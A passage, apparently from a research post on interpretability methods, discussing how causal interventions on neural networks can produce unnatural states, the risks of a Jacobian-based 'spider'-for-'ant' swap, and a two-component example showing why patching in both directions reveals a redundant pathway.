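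Later studies treat the problem as more general. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention produce states unlike those the network naturally produces. Some of these differences are harmless, but others can activate hidden pathways and so seem to confirm the researcher's hypothesis. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) gives real models artificial pathways that have no effect on the test prompts. The researchers therefore know when an intervention has succeeded through the wrong pathway, and can score methods for detecting this.

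The J-lens swaps, such as "spider" for "ant", carry some of the same risk. There is more reason to trust them, because they act on the residual stream and because nobody searched for the directions that would best change a particular answer. But the averaged Jacobian partly reflects how later layers respond to states that real text may never produce. It would help to check whether states from ordinary prompts about spiders and ants differ along these directions, and whether replacing the whole state has a similar effect.

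Even a whole-state patch can miss a pathway that the model uses. *Dead Salmons* gives the example of two components, A and B, that both copy an input of 0 or 1. The output is 1 if either component is 1. When the input is 1, setting A to 0 changes nothing, because B still produces the output. When the input is 0, setting A to 1 changes the output to 1. Patching in both directions therefore reveals A's role, while removing A alone would not.
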